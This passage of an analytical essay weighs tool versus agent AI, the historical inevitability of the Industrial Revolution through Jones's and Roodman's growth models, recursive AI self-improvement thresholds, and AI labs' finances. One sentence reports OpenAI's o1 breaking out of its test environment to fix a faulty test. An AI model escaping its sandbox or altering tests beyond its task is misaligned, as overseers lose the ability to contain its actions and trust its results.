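Gwern makes the stronger claim that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. For example, a collection of random robot-arm movements might not contain a single successful grip, so a system that only studied the collection could never learn to pick things up. An agent could try a movement, see how close it came, and try a better one. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself. Gwern also offers a simple proof that, with enough data, the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions.

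The proof shows only that the best agent would be no worse, and it ignores cost and safety. The examples are more persuasive, but they concern how developers train a system, and Drexler answers them well by separating development from use. A developer can let a program play millions of games against itself, then freeze it and sell it as a tool that recommends moves. Language models provide evidence for both sides. They got most of their knowledge by predicting existing text, but they improved a great deal at mathematics and programming once developers also trained them by trial and error.

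Such training may produce behaviour nobody asked for. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that AIs behave more like agents as training makes them more effective, whether or not their makers want this. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test.

A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. Holden Karnofsky, who popularised the idea of tool AI, described both as programs that calculate the best action, which a tool displays and an agent carries out. He found this reassuring because a developer could always choose to display the action. But anyone who has the tool can write a few lines of code to carry out each recommendation and request the next. Better tools would therefore reduce what a country loses by banning agents, but also make the ban easier to break.

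These arguments show that tools will often lose to agents, but not that weak AI will lose to strong AI, because an agent can be a specialist. A robot that can only clean rooms is weak AI, and so is a self-driving taxi. But if a different narrow agent took over each job, the economy would have Drexler's comprehensive services, which would be strong AI.

### What firms handed over in 2025 and 2026

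If agents have such an advantage, firms should have started replacing assistants with agents as soon as the agents worked well enough. Programmers switched quickly. In 2024 most of them used AI to suggest the next few lines of code, and by the end of 2025 many were giving whole tasks to agents that wrote, ran and corrected the code themselves. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that delegated tasks, with little back and forth, made up 77% of the traffic it sampled from businesses that had built its models into their own software, compared with about half among users of its chatbot. But firms write such software mainly for tasks they already expect to automate, and a delegated task is usually only a small part of somebody's job.

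Across the economy, agents spread more slowly. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed nearly 2,000 people in mid-2025, and 23% said their organisations were scaling up an agent somewhere in the business. Another 39% said theirs were experimenting with agents. The OECD found that by late 2026 most firms that used AI had still not reorganised around it, so assistants probably remained the usual form of AI at work.

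Some firms went back to using more people. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service staff. In 2025 its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the AI for routine questions.

Much of the remaining supervision is needed because AI is unreliable. By Naam's adjusted figures, AI succeeds 80% of the time on OpenAI tasks of about 16 minutes. If failures were independent and nobody corrected them, the chance of completing an eight-hour day of 30 such tasks without a failure would be 0.8^30, or about 0.1%. Agents can work unaided for much longer in programming because they can run the code, see that it fails and try again, whereas in other work a person would have to do the checking.

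Whether human review is worthwhile also depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose having a person review a piece of work costs $10 and catches 80% of errors. If the AI makes a serious error in one case out of 100, the review is worth paying for when an error costs more than $1,250. If the AI improves to one error in 10,000, the threshold rises to $125,000. A firm that cared only about cost would then stop reviewing refunds and routine emails but keep reviewing surgery and large contracts. Supervision would shrink as AI improved, but it would not disappear. It would shrink faster if reviewers lost their skills, because they would catch fewer errors.

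The law requires some human supervision regardless of its cost. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, so an insurer there can't leave that decision to software, however accurate the software becomes. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. Such rules can be relaxed, as they were for driverless taxis. Regulators first required a safety driver in the car, then let companies remove the driver after enough testing. In 2025 Waymo carried paying passengers in several American cities without a driver, while remote staff sent guidance when a car got stuck.

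## Whether the first Industrial Revolution was bound to happen

Economists and historians have long disagreed about whether the first Industrial Revolution was bound to happen. People who believe that rules keeping humans in charge of machines may only slow an unstoppable change often cite that revolution, which went ahead although workers smashed machines and governments tried to protect old trades. The comparison supports their view only if the revolution was bound to happen.

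In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (1999), the economist Charles Jones built a mathematical model of the world economy from 25,000 BC onwards, in steps of 25 years, and worked out the conditions under which living standards would take off.

### People, ideas and land

In Jones's model, people produce ideas, and ideas make it possible to feed more people, who then produce ideas faster. But the amount of land is fixed, so each extra farmer adds less food than the one before. For most of history, these diminishing returns nearly offset the effect of new ideas on consumption per person. World population grew about 50-fold between 25,000 BC and AD 1, but in the model the average person's yearly consumption rose only from $270 to $298, in 1990 dollars.

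Ideas can overcome the shortage of land because many people can use the same idea at once. Two farmers can't plough different fields with one ox, but both can copy a better plough. Jones describes the production of ideas with one equation:

new ideas = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

Here *L* is the number of people looking for ideas, *A* is the stock of ideas they already have, and *δ* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated effort. Jones sets it at 3/4, so twice as many researchers find about 68% more ideas. The exponent *φ* is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if they make later ones harder because people have already found the easy ideas.

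Jones uses a *φ* of 1/2, which means that a fourfold increase in knowledge doubles the number of new ideas each researcher finds. Relative to existing knowledge, though, each researcher then adds only half as much as before. Growth would therefore keep slowing if the number of researchers stayed fixed, and steady growth requires that number to keep rising.

The returns to research are the technical progress that a given increase in research effort yields. In this model, the ratio *λ*/(1 − *φ*) measures them over the long run. Dividing the idea equation by *A* gives technology's growth rate, *δL*^*λ*/*A*^(1−*φ*). This rate stays constant only if *A*^(1−*φ*) grows as fast as *L*^*λ*, so *A* must grow *λ*/(1 − *φ*) times as fast as *L*. At Jones's values the ratio is 1.5, so technology eventually grows by 1.5% for every 1% growth in the number of researchers.

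Growth in population also crowds the land. If labour has an exponent of *β* in the production of goods, 1% more workers on the same land reduces output per worker by about (1 − *β*)%. Living standards take off if ideas add more than crowding takes away:

*λσ*/(1 − *φ*) > 1 − *β*

The remaining symbol, *σ*, measures how strongly ideas raise output, and Jones sets it at 1. With *β* at 2/3, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is about 0.33, so take-off occurs. Each doubling of the population eventually makes technology about 2.8 times as good, while crowding alone would cut output per worker by only a fifth.

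The margin looks wide, because *φ* would have to fall to −1.25 for the two sides to be equal if the other values stayed the same. Each doubling of technology would then cut the number of new ideas a researcher finds by 58%. At that value or lower, take-off would never happen. Technology would still improve forever, but the gains would go into feeding more people, and nobody would become permanently richer. However, nobody has measured *φ* for any period before modern statistics. Jones chose 1/2 partly because much higher values would have implied that people in 5000 BC spent as large a share of output on invention as people do now.

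### The reward for inventing

Jones first ran the model with a constant 0.5% of output going to inventors. It produced thousands of years of near-stagnation and then a take-off at roughly the right time, but the population was too large. To match the population estimates exactly, he let the inventors' share vary. For periods when population fell or hardly grew, he reduced productivity instead, as a war or a plague would. The inventors' share also determines how many people do research, because workers in the model move to whichever job pays better.

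In this second simulation, the world produced about 110,000 times as many new ideas per year in the twentieth century as between 25,000 and 10,000 BC. That figure is the product of three factors, apart from rounding.

| What grew | By how much | Effect on yearly ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | About 500-fold | 108-fold |
| Earlier knowledge | About 18-fold | 4-fold |
| Inventors' share of output | About 1,500-fold | 245-fold |

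Jones concluded that better rewards for inventors, through patents, prizes and secure property in general, were the most important factor in the move to modern growth. In the next year's version, Jones (2000) added "arguably" to this claim.

He then asked what would have happened if the inventors' share had stayed at its nineteenth-century level of 0.4% instead of rising to 5%. In the model, take-off still came, but more than 300 years later. He concluded that the model's basic workings made some industrial revolution inevitable, at least for the values he considered, but that the historical one was not inevitable because its timing depended largely on institutions.

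The weakest part of this analysis is the series for inventors' rewards, which is not based on observations. Jones assumed a figure of 5% for the twentieth century and chose the earlier values to make the simulated population fit the estimates. The series therefore includes the effects of everything else that changed population growth, such as new crops, a milder climate or better government. Some of its values are hard to believe as rewards. The share is zero from 1100 to 1500, although Europeans invented spectacles and the printing press in that period. It then falls from 0.9% in the eighteenth century to 0.4% in the nineteenth, when industry was spreading fast. The factor of 245 is better understood as a measure of what population and earlier knowledge fail to explain.

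The take-off in the simulation also comes late. Average consumption rises only from $559 in 1800 to $603 in 1900, then passes $3,000 by 2000. The 300-year delay is therefore a delay in the worldwide rise in living standards during the twentieth century, and we can infer little from it about when cotton mills would have appeared in Lancashire. The model also has population growth peaking in about 2025, some sixty years after the actual peak. These details affect the 300-year figure but not Jones's distinction between "an" and "the" revolution.

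### Models that build in an answer

Kremer (1993) had used a simpler version of the same idea in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. If each person is equally likely to invent something, technology improves in proportion to the number of people. If technology also limits how many people can live, the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. Kremer's figures broadly fit this prediction. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600.

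Kremer also compared five regions that rising seas separated after the ice age, and found that by 1500 their levels of technology ranked in order of land area. His theory predicts this ranking, but larger regions also had more plants and animals to domesticate, which could also explain it. On his account, the Industrial Revolution continued a long acceleration in growth. His statistical tests were less clear, since he found no break in the trend at 1800 with the full data but could find one if he left out the years after 1960.

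*Understanding growth in Europe, 1700–1870* (Mokyr and Voth, 2009) compares later models, which add other mechanisms. Oded Galor and David Weil start from Kremer's link between population and ideas. In their model, education becomes more valuable as technology changes faster, because it helps people cope with change. Parents eventually have fewer children and educate them better, which speeds up technological change again. All of this follows from the starting conditions, so Jones counts their model among those that make something like an industrial revolution inevitable.

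Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's model makes the Industrial Revolution inevitable more directly. Their economy can use an old method of production that needs land or a modern one that doesn't. In each 35-year generation, productivity rises by 3.2% in the old method and by 52% in the modern one, even while nobody uses the modern one. The modern method therefore gains about 47% on the old one every generation, and would make up a thousandfold disadvantage in about 620 years. But this assumes most of what needs explaining, since it is unclear how people could improve a method for centuries without using it. Mokyr and Voth add that farming and industry both became more productive when growth accelerated, by some measures at similar rates.

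In other models, take-off depends on an outside shock or on luck. Robert Lucas's model requires a shock that raises the return to education and skills. In Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti's model, new industries need large investments, but poor households avoid putting all their savings into one risky project, so an economy that could industrialise can stay poor. If a few early projects succeed, people become rich enough to spread their risks and growth then sustains itself, so two identical economies can end up far apart because one was lucky at the start. Mokyr and Voth doubt that this describes Britain, where most early factories were small and their owners often had money in several other businesses.

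These economists' models can reproduce both the long stagnation and the take-off, but they differ on whether the take-off had to happen, so a good fit to the past can't settle the matter. Evidence on the separate mechanisms is more useful, and some of it counts against the link between population and ideas. Mokyr and Voth point out that larger countries didn't grow faster. Britain's population barely grew in the half century before 1750, and France had far more people. China's population rose from 130 million in 1650 to 420 million in 1850 without an industrial revolution.

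Kremer had anticipated this objection. Ideas cross borders, so a small country can grow rich on what others invent, as Belgium did. The relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, directly or through a chain of neighbours. This reply answers the objection but limits the theory to predicting a take-off somewhere in a large connected region such as Eurasia, within some very long period. It can't predict which country would go first or in which century.

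### Chance, coal and culture

Historians who stress contingency mostly try to explain why industrialisation began where and when it did. In 1977 the economic historian Nicholas Crafts challenged the assumption that because Britain industrialised before France, it must have had some decisive advantage. If inventions such as the cotton-spinning machines came partly by luck, France might have had an equal chance of industrialising first, and historians looking for the cause of Britain's lead would still find something to credit.

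Robert Allen argues that machines that replaced workers with fuel were worth developing in eighteenth-century England but would have lost money elsewhere. A boom in trade had made English wages unusually high, and England had large, easily reached deposits of coal. By his calculations, a spinning jenny paid for itself in England, hardly did so in France and would have made a loss in India. Early steam engines burned so much coal that they were worth running almost only at coal mines. Engineers there spent decades making them more efficient, until factories far from a mine could afford to run them.

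On this account, the revolution depended on an accident of geology, and no choice could have made up for a lack of coal. But the evidence on wages is disputed. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider found that women who spun by hand, the workers the first machines replaced, earned very little. If they are right, high wages can't be why those machines were invented, though cheap coal could still explain the steam engine.

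Kenneth Pomeranz compared England with the lower Yangzi, the richest part of China, and argued that the two were about equally prosperous until the late eighteenth century. Britain then escaped the limits of its own land by burning coal and by importing cotton and sugar that enslaved people grew in the Americas. China also had plenty of coal, but most of it lay far north of the Yangzi. Later estimates suggest that England pulled ahead earlier than Pomeranz first thought, perhaps around 1700. His comparison would still be hard to reconcile with Kremer's theory, because China had a large population, busy markets and skilled craftsmen for centuries without a take-off in growth.

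Joel Mokyr (2004), in *Long-term Economic Growth and the History of Technology*, argues that a lack of useful knowledge limited growth before 1750. He attributes the growth that did occur mainly to trade and better institutions, which can make a society richer for centuries even if its technology stays the same. People invented important things but rarely knew why they worked. They made iron without metallurgy and practised medicine without microbiology, so they soon ran out of ways to improve on what they had discovered by luck.

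Progress also depended on what Mokyr calls access costs, the time and money it takes to find out what others already know. Printing lowered these costs, and so did the habit of publishing discoveries openly. In later work he traces that habit to a culture in which European scholars competed for reputation across many rival states, and could move to another if one ruler persecuted them. In Jones's equation, by contrast, one person's idea immediately becomes part of everyone's stock. If Mokyr is right, a society could have plenty of people and ideas and still not have an industrial revolution, because the ideas didn't reach those who could build on them.

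Jack Goldstone has described earlier bursts of growth that faded, including those of Song China and the Dutch Republic, and thinks Britain's might have faded too without the steam engine. Jones's simulation has a similar episode, in which consumption reached $352 per person in 500 BC and fell to $298 by AD 1. Jones suggests that some societies created rewards for inventors and later abolished them. He adds that such rewards achieve more in a larger world because more people can respond to them.

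These failures show that no particular burst was bound to last, but also that societies kept having them. If each burst had a 10% chance of becoming self-sustaining, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Historians who study one burst will therefore be right to think its success was unlikely, while economists who study the whole series will think that an eventual success was almost inevitable. The 10% is invented, and the result would be quite different if all the bursts lacked the same thing, such as cheap coal or a scientific culture.

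### Whether growth is heading for another break

If growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, the Industrial Revolution might be one step in a longer acceleration, and another step might be due. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tested this in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and explained it in plainer language in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of the world's total output since 10,000 BC and a rule that makes growth depend on the size of the economy:

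growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*

Here *y* is output and *s* is a constant. If *B* is zero, growth is steady, and if it is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's full model adds random shocks, and his best estimate of *B* is 0.55.

If *B* is above zero, the model's output becomes infinite in a finite time. Suppose the economy takes 20 years to double and *B* is 0.55. Each later doubling would take about 68% as long as the one before, so the next three would take 13.7, 9.3 and 6.4 years. Infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit into about 63 years. In Roodman's fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

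Roodman takes the result to mean that the world economy is unstable and could either collapse or grow explosively, most plausibly because of AI. He doesn't expect infinite output. He also argues that standard models produce steady growth mainly because economists assume that technology improves at a fixed rate. If a richer society instead invests more in technology, as it does in everything else, growth tends to speed up. In one of his examples, output rises fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the next. Growth can speed up even while the returns to research are falling, if the resources going into research grow fast enough.

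But his own tests count against a smooth acceleration. He fitted the model to the data before each date and compared its predictions with what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulated values, so the nineteenth century broke with the earlier trend. Since 1990, output has been well below the model's predictions. Ignoring random shocks, for output to reach infinity in 2047, growth would have had to be about 6.5% a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* likewise found that the last half-century had fallen far behind the long-run trend.

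Falling birth rates could explain why growth in the leading economies has not sped up since about 1880. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, even steady growth requires a growing population in the most plausible models, and growth accelerates only if more output leads to more people. It did for most of history, but that link broke when rich people began to have fewer children.

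In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepts that growth increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend of accelerating growth. A single transition would fit the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. His main objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

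Comparing datasets can't easily correct the errors either, because the datasets share sources. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, found that one well-known series relies heavily on an atlas of population history for its figures before 1500, and that another uses Kremer's population estimates. Researchers infer early output figures from population by assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence (Hanson 2000), so these figures are not separate evidence. For example, Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is 4 million people times $400 per person.

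In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended the claim that growth had accelerated. World output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at that rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes. But he conceded that an error in the figure for AD 1 could undermine this argument. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, it would have risen about 100-fold over the earlier period at the same rate. Kremer's data show population rising about 40-fold over those 10,000 years, and the estimates are too poor to rule out 100-fold.

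In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel mainly tested whether growth rose in exact proportion to the size of the economy, which would make *B* equal to 1. Roodman commented that any value above zero eventually produces an explosion, and Garfinkel agreed that it was more important to test whether *B* is above zero. His regression on population data up to 1700 gave a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5 for the equivalent of *B*, which includes steady growth and many degrees of acceleration.

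Garfinkel's criticism is convincing for the period between the invention of farming and about 1500. It doesn't affect the longer comparison, because growth in the Stone Age must have been minute or the world would have filled up with people. So the growth rate certainly rose, but nobody can tell whether it rose smoothly or in a few jumps. On the smooth view, the slow growth of recent decades is an interruption and acceleration should resume. Robin Hanson favors the jump view, and expects that after the next jump the economy could double in a matter of days, but he bases that figure on very few earlier jumps. If the Industrial Revolution was a single transition with its own causes, the growth record gives no particular reason to expect another.

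### What carries over to AI

The first Industrial Revolution shows that growth can rise to several times its old rate and stay there for generations. By Lucas's figures, which Jones cites, world output per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1750 to 1850, by 0.88% over the next century and by 2.2% from 1950 to 1990. The growth rate increased thirteenfold, but this took about two centuries. The precedent therefore makes a lasting rise in growth more credible than a sudden one.

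The link between output and ideas may carry over too. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that falling birth rates explain why growth levelled off after accelerating for so long. If AI could do research, a richer economy could again produce more researchers, by building machines instead of raising children, and Jones's *L* would again rise with output. Bottlenecks outside research could still hold growth back.

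Even if strong AI is bound to transform the economy eventually, patents, taxes and public funding could greatly change when that happens, as rewards for inventors changed the timing of the Industrial Revolution in Jones's model.

The accidents that historians describe are less relevant to strong AI. Nobody in 1700 was trying to start an industrial revolution, so it depended on craftsmen whose solutions to local problems, such as flooded mines, happened to lead to further advances. Today many companies are trying to build strong AI, and they can read each other's papers within hours. Luck in who makes each discovery should therefore matter less, unless strong AI needs an ingredient that all of these companies lack.

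We can't tell from a single case how likely the Industrial Revolution was. It was only twice as likely to happen if it was certain as if it had a 50% chance, so the fact that it happened is weak evidence that it was certain. Germany and Japan also industrialised, but they aren't independent cases because they copied existing machines.

We also can't learn from the past case whether people could refuse an industrial revolution. Rulers and guilds fought particular machines, but nobody in 1700 could have decided against the Industrial Revolution as a whole, because nobody knew it was coming. Governments today have at least heard the forecasts about strong AI and could act on them before it exists.

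## Whether weak AI leads on to strong AI

The time governments have to act before strong AI exists depends partly on weak AI. As weak AI spreads, it can generate money for research, supply data and do some of the research itself, which could make strong AI arrive sooner. It can also give people practice in living with AI before machines can replace them.

### Four routes

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
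|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pay for computing power | Customers' payments and investors' money | Data centres, larger training runs, more experiments | Revenue grows more slowly than the bills |
| Use supplies data | Records of tasks, corrections and failures | Training material and a list of weaknesses to fix | Customers keep their data private, or nobody can tell whether an answer was good |
| AI speeds AI research | Systems that write code and run experiments | More efficient ways to train models | Work waits for people or chips, and new ideas get harder to find |
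| Organisations rebuild their work | Digital records, written procedures, rules on who is responsible | Workplaces where a later system can take over more | The new procedures or the law still require a person |

Anthropic's accounts show the first route working, with customers for weak AI paying for a large part of the search for something stronger. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. Revenue in that half-year was almost twice the $8.9 billion it spent on computing. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, because notes and other instruments it had issued to investors rose in value as the company did. Its operating loss was $693 million.

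The second route works best in programming. If a model's code fails a test and a programmer corrects it, the model's developer has a record of the mistake and the right answer. But if a model gives a manager bad advice about a merger, nobody may know for years, and even then other causes could explain the result. Many business customers also refuse to let developers train on their data.

The last route affects how quickly strong AI would spread more than whether anyone could build it. In Mint, Raghuram Rajan, an economist and former governor of India's central bank, describes Ode, a joint venture through which Anthropic places engineers inside companies outside the technology industry. To automate a bank's customer service, the engineers would have to connect a model to the bank's accounts, write down the rules for refunds and decide which cases need a person. A better model could later use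 the same connections and rules. If so, firms might finish most of the slow reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect before strong AI arrives.

### Time for society to adapt

The spread of weak AI also helps people prepare for strong AI. Courts can settle who is liable for a machine's mistakes while those mistakes are still small, schools can find out which skills keep their value, and safety researchers can study failures in systems that people can still switch off.

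The gradual spread of AI gives society time to adapt only if laws, training and safety practice improve at least as fast as the models do. Suppose a hospital records every scan that its AI misreads. The developer can use the record to train a better model, and the regulator can use it to decide which scans a doctor must check. But if the developer releases an improved model every six months and the regulator takes three years to write a rule, each rule will be about six models out of date when it takes effect.

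Rajan thinks society is currently losing this race, and he welcomes the political pressure in the United States to slow the building of data centres. If computing power is scarcer, he expects investors to make companies use less of it to develop new models. AI would also cost more to use, so fewer employers would replace staff with it. But he also observes that the cost of training pushes AI companies to show revenue quickly, and that replacing workers brings in revenue faster than redesigning their jobs. A shortage of computing power could therefore delay strong AI and still encourage companies to sell weak AI as a replacement for workers.

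### When software research feeds itself

The first two routes depend on customers continuing to use and pay for AI. The third might eventually sustain itself, because better AI could find ways to improve AI further.

Suppose AI does all the research on its own software and the number of chips never changes. Software efficiency is the capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. When it doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. But AI finds the easy improvements first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research to date doubles. This is the return to research from Jones's model, applied to software.

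Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 0.7, total research has to grow about 2.7-fold to double efficiency again, but the AI is only working twice as fast, so the next doubling takes longer. If *r* is 1.3, it has to grow only 1.7-fold, so the next doubling is quicker. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

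| Doubling of software efficiency | Months needed if *r* = 0.7 | Months needed if *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16 | 10 |
| Third | 22 | 9 |
| Fourth | 29 | 7 |
| Fifth | 39 | 6 |
| All of the first ten | 642 (about 53 years) | 65 (about 5 years) |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. With a yield below 1, progress can continue, but people have to keep adding chips, money or researchers to maintain the pace. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which progress can be rapid without amplifying itself, and can begin to amplify itself before anyone sees it accelerate. The early rows of the table illustrate the second possibility, because researchers who measured efficiency imprecisely could easily mistake 10 months for 12. In that model, companies that share improvements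 can also pass the threshold together when none has passed it alone, so measurements from a single laboratory might miss the change.

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so one also has to know how much a better model adds to the effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, attempted this calculation in September. They measured capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, and multiplied three quantities:

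(return to research) × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software efficiency) > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency, staff and computing power had each roughly tripled every year. Data on past models suggest that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index. Each point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, are one point apart.

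Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. In February 2025 there was no clear evidence of any gain, and the index had since risen by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9%. They concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough but seemed to be getting stronger.

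This conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The threshold depends on the return to research: it would be 22% at a return of 0.7 and 12% at 1.3. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% average. That average may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of them would have been worth 19%.

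The 9% figure may also be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to the work of staff, and research needs chips for experiments too. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its computing power for research and development on experiments and other work besides the final training runs. A laboratory with four times as many ideas but the same chips could not test four times as many.

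Even an acceleration that passed the threshold might be short or narrow. If one part of a training system already works at 50% of its theoretical limit, AI can at most double its efficiency. Amdahl's law also limits the gains, because as AI makes other steps more efficient, any step it can't improve comes to take up nearly all the computing. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect spurts of growth. They also think AI may become superhuman at improving code and mathematics without improving as much at the less tidy work that makes up most of the economy. That would be a dramatic acceleration in weak AI, but it would lead to strong AI only if the narrow systems discovered something general, such as how to learn a new job from a few examples.

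### What the laboratories report about themselves

Most of the figures that laboratories publish about AI's part in their research measure something easier than scientific progress. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But AI can write long programs where short ones would do, and more code doesn't necessarily make for better experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The company presumably thinks the spending is worthwhile, but the figure shows how much AI it used, not what it discovered. The share must also have started at 1% or less to grow that much.

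Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, which comes closer to testing research judgment. Its model Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. That is a substantial improvement in a skill many people expected AI to lack. However, Anthropic designed the comparison and published the result itself, and choosing the better next step in a project is only part of deciding which project to pursue.

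People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on tasks that experienced programmers were doing in their own projects. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The tools have improved a great deal since the trial, but it is still a good reason to discount such reports.

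On standard tests of AI research, models usually beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise a program, but they still fail most complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give randomly chosen teams more AI or more chips and measure how much more progress they make. Cunningham and colleagues also found no data on what laboratories spend on running AI researchers, and want the laboratories to publish it.

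### Whether the money will last

Until research can sustain itself, progress depends on somebody paying for more chips. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the whole year.

This spending has outgrown what most of them earn. In the third quarter of 2025, Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after their investments. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The largest technology companies now borrow heavily to keep building. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that five of them issued $218 billion of bonds in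 nine months, and that Bank of America thinks capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027.

Investors became nervous in the autumn. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled to a full year) was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. The Korea Times' *KOSPI's seven-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (2026) reports that South Korea's main share index, which depends heavily on chipmakers, fell 5% on the news. OpenAI plans to spend about $750 billion on computing power through 2030, an average of nearly $190 billion a year over four years, or almost four times its present revenue.

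The revenue figure comes from the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not confirm it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reports a spokesperson's reply that annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter. OpenAI may also have lost some business to Anthropic, which competes for the same customers. Anthropic told prospective investors that its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*. A stall at OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that overall demand for AI has stalled.

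But even Anthropic has to keep growing. It has committed to paying at least $265.6 billion for computing and infrastructure by June 2030, or about $66 billion a year. At the third-quarter rate, that would take nearly all its revenue, leaving little to pay staff. Unlike smaller companies with similar commitments, it could survive a few disappointing years, because it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June and then raised $93.5 billion by selling shares in November (The Korea Times, *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

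In its December outlook, the OECD modelled a crash in which share prices fall, energy prices stay high and risky borrowing becomes more expensive. This scenario reduces world growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027 and 0.6 in 2028. Al Bayan's *منظمة التعاون الاقتصادي* gives the OECD's main forecast for 2027 as 3.3%, so growth would fall to about 2.6%. The published totals don't separate the effect of AI from that of energy, and the OECD's chief economist said the scenario was not a prediction. According to the outlook quoted by Common Dreams, AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another, so if one can't pay, its suppliers lose a customer and its investors lose money at the same time. Losses could then reach private lenders and banks.

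A crash would also remove growth that building data centres now adds. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment has added 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)). This large effect comes from building the data centres, not from the work done by the AI in them.

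### Chips, electricity, data and ideas

Companies with enough money still can't always buy the chips and computing capacity they need. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered computing capacity late, although its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon, Google and Microsoft have been unwilling to supply all the capacity Anthropic wants, partly because they increasingly see it as a competitor (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*). The memory maker SK hynix says its capacity is practically sold out until 2029 (*SK hynix Aktie stürzt um 6,3%*). These shortages would ease if investment fell, so a crash and a chip shortage would partly offset each other.

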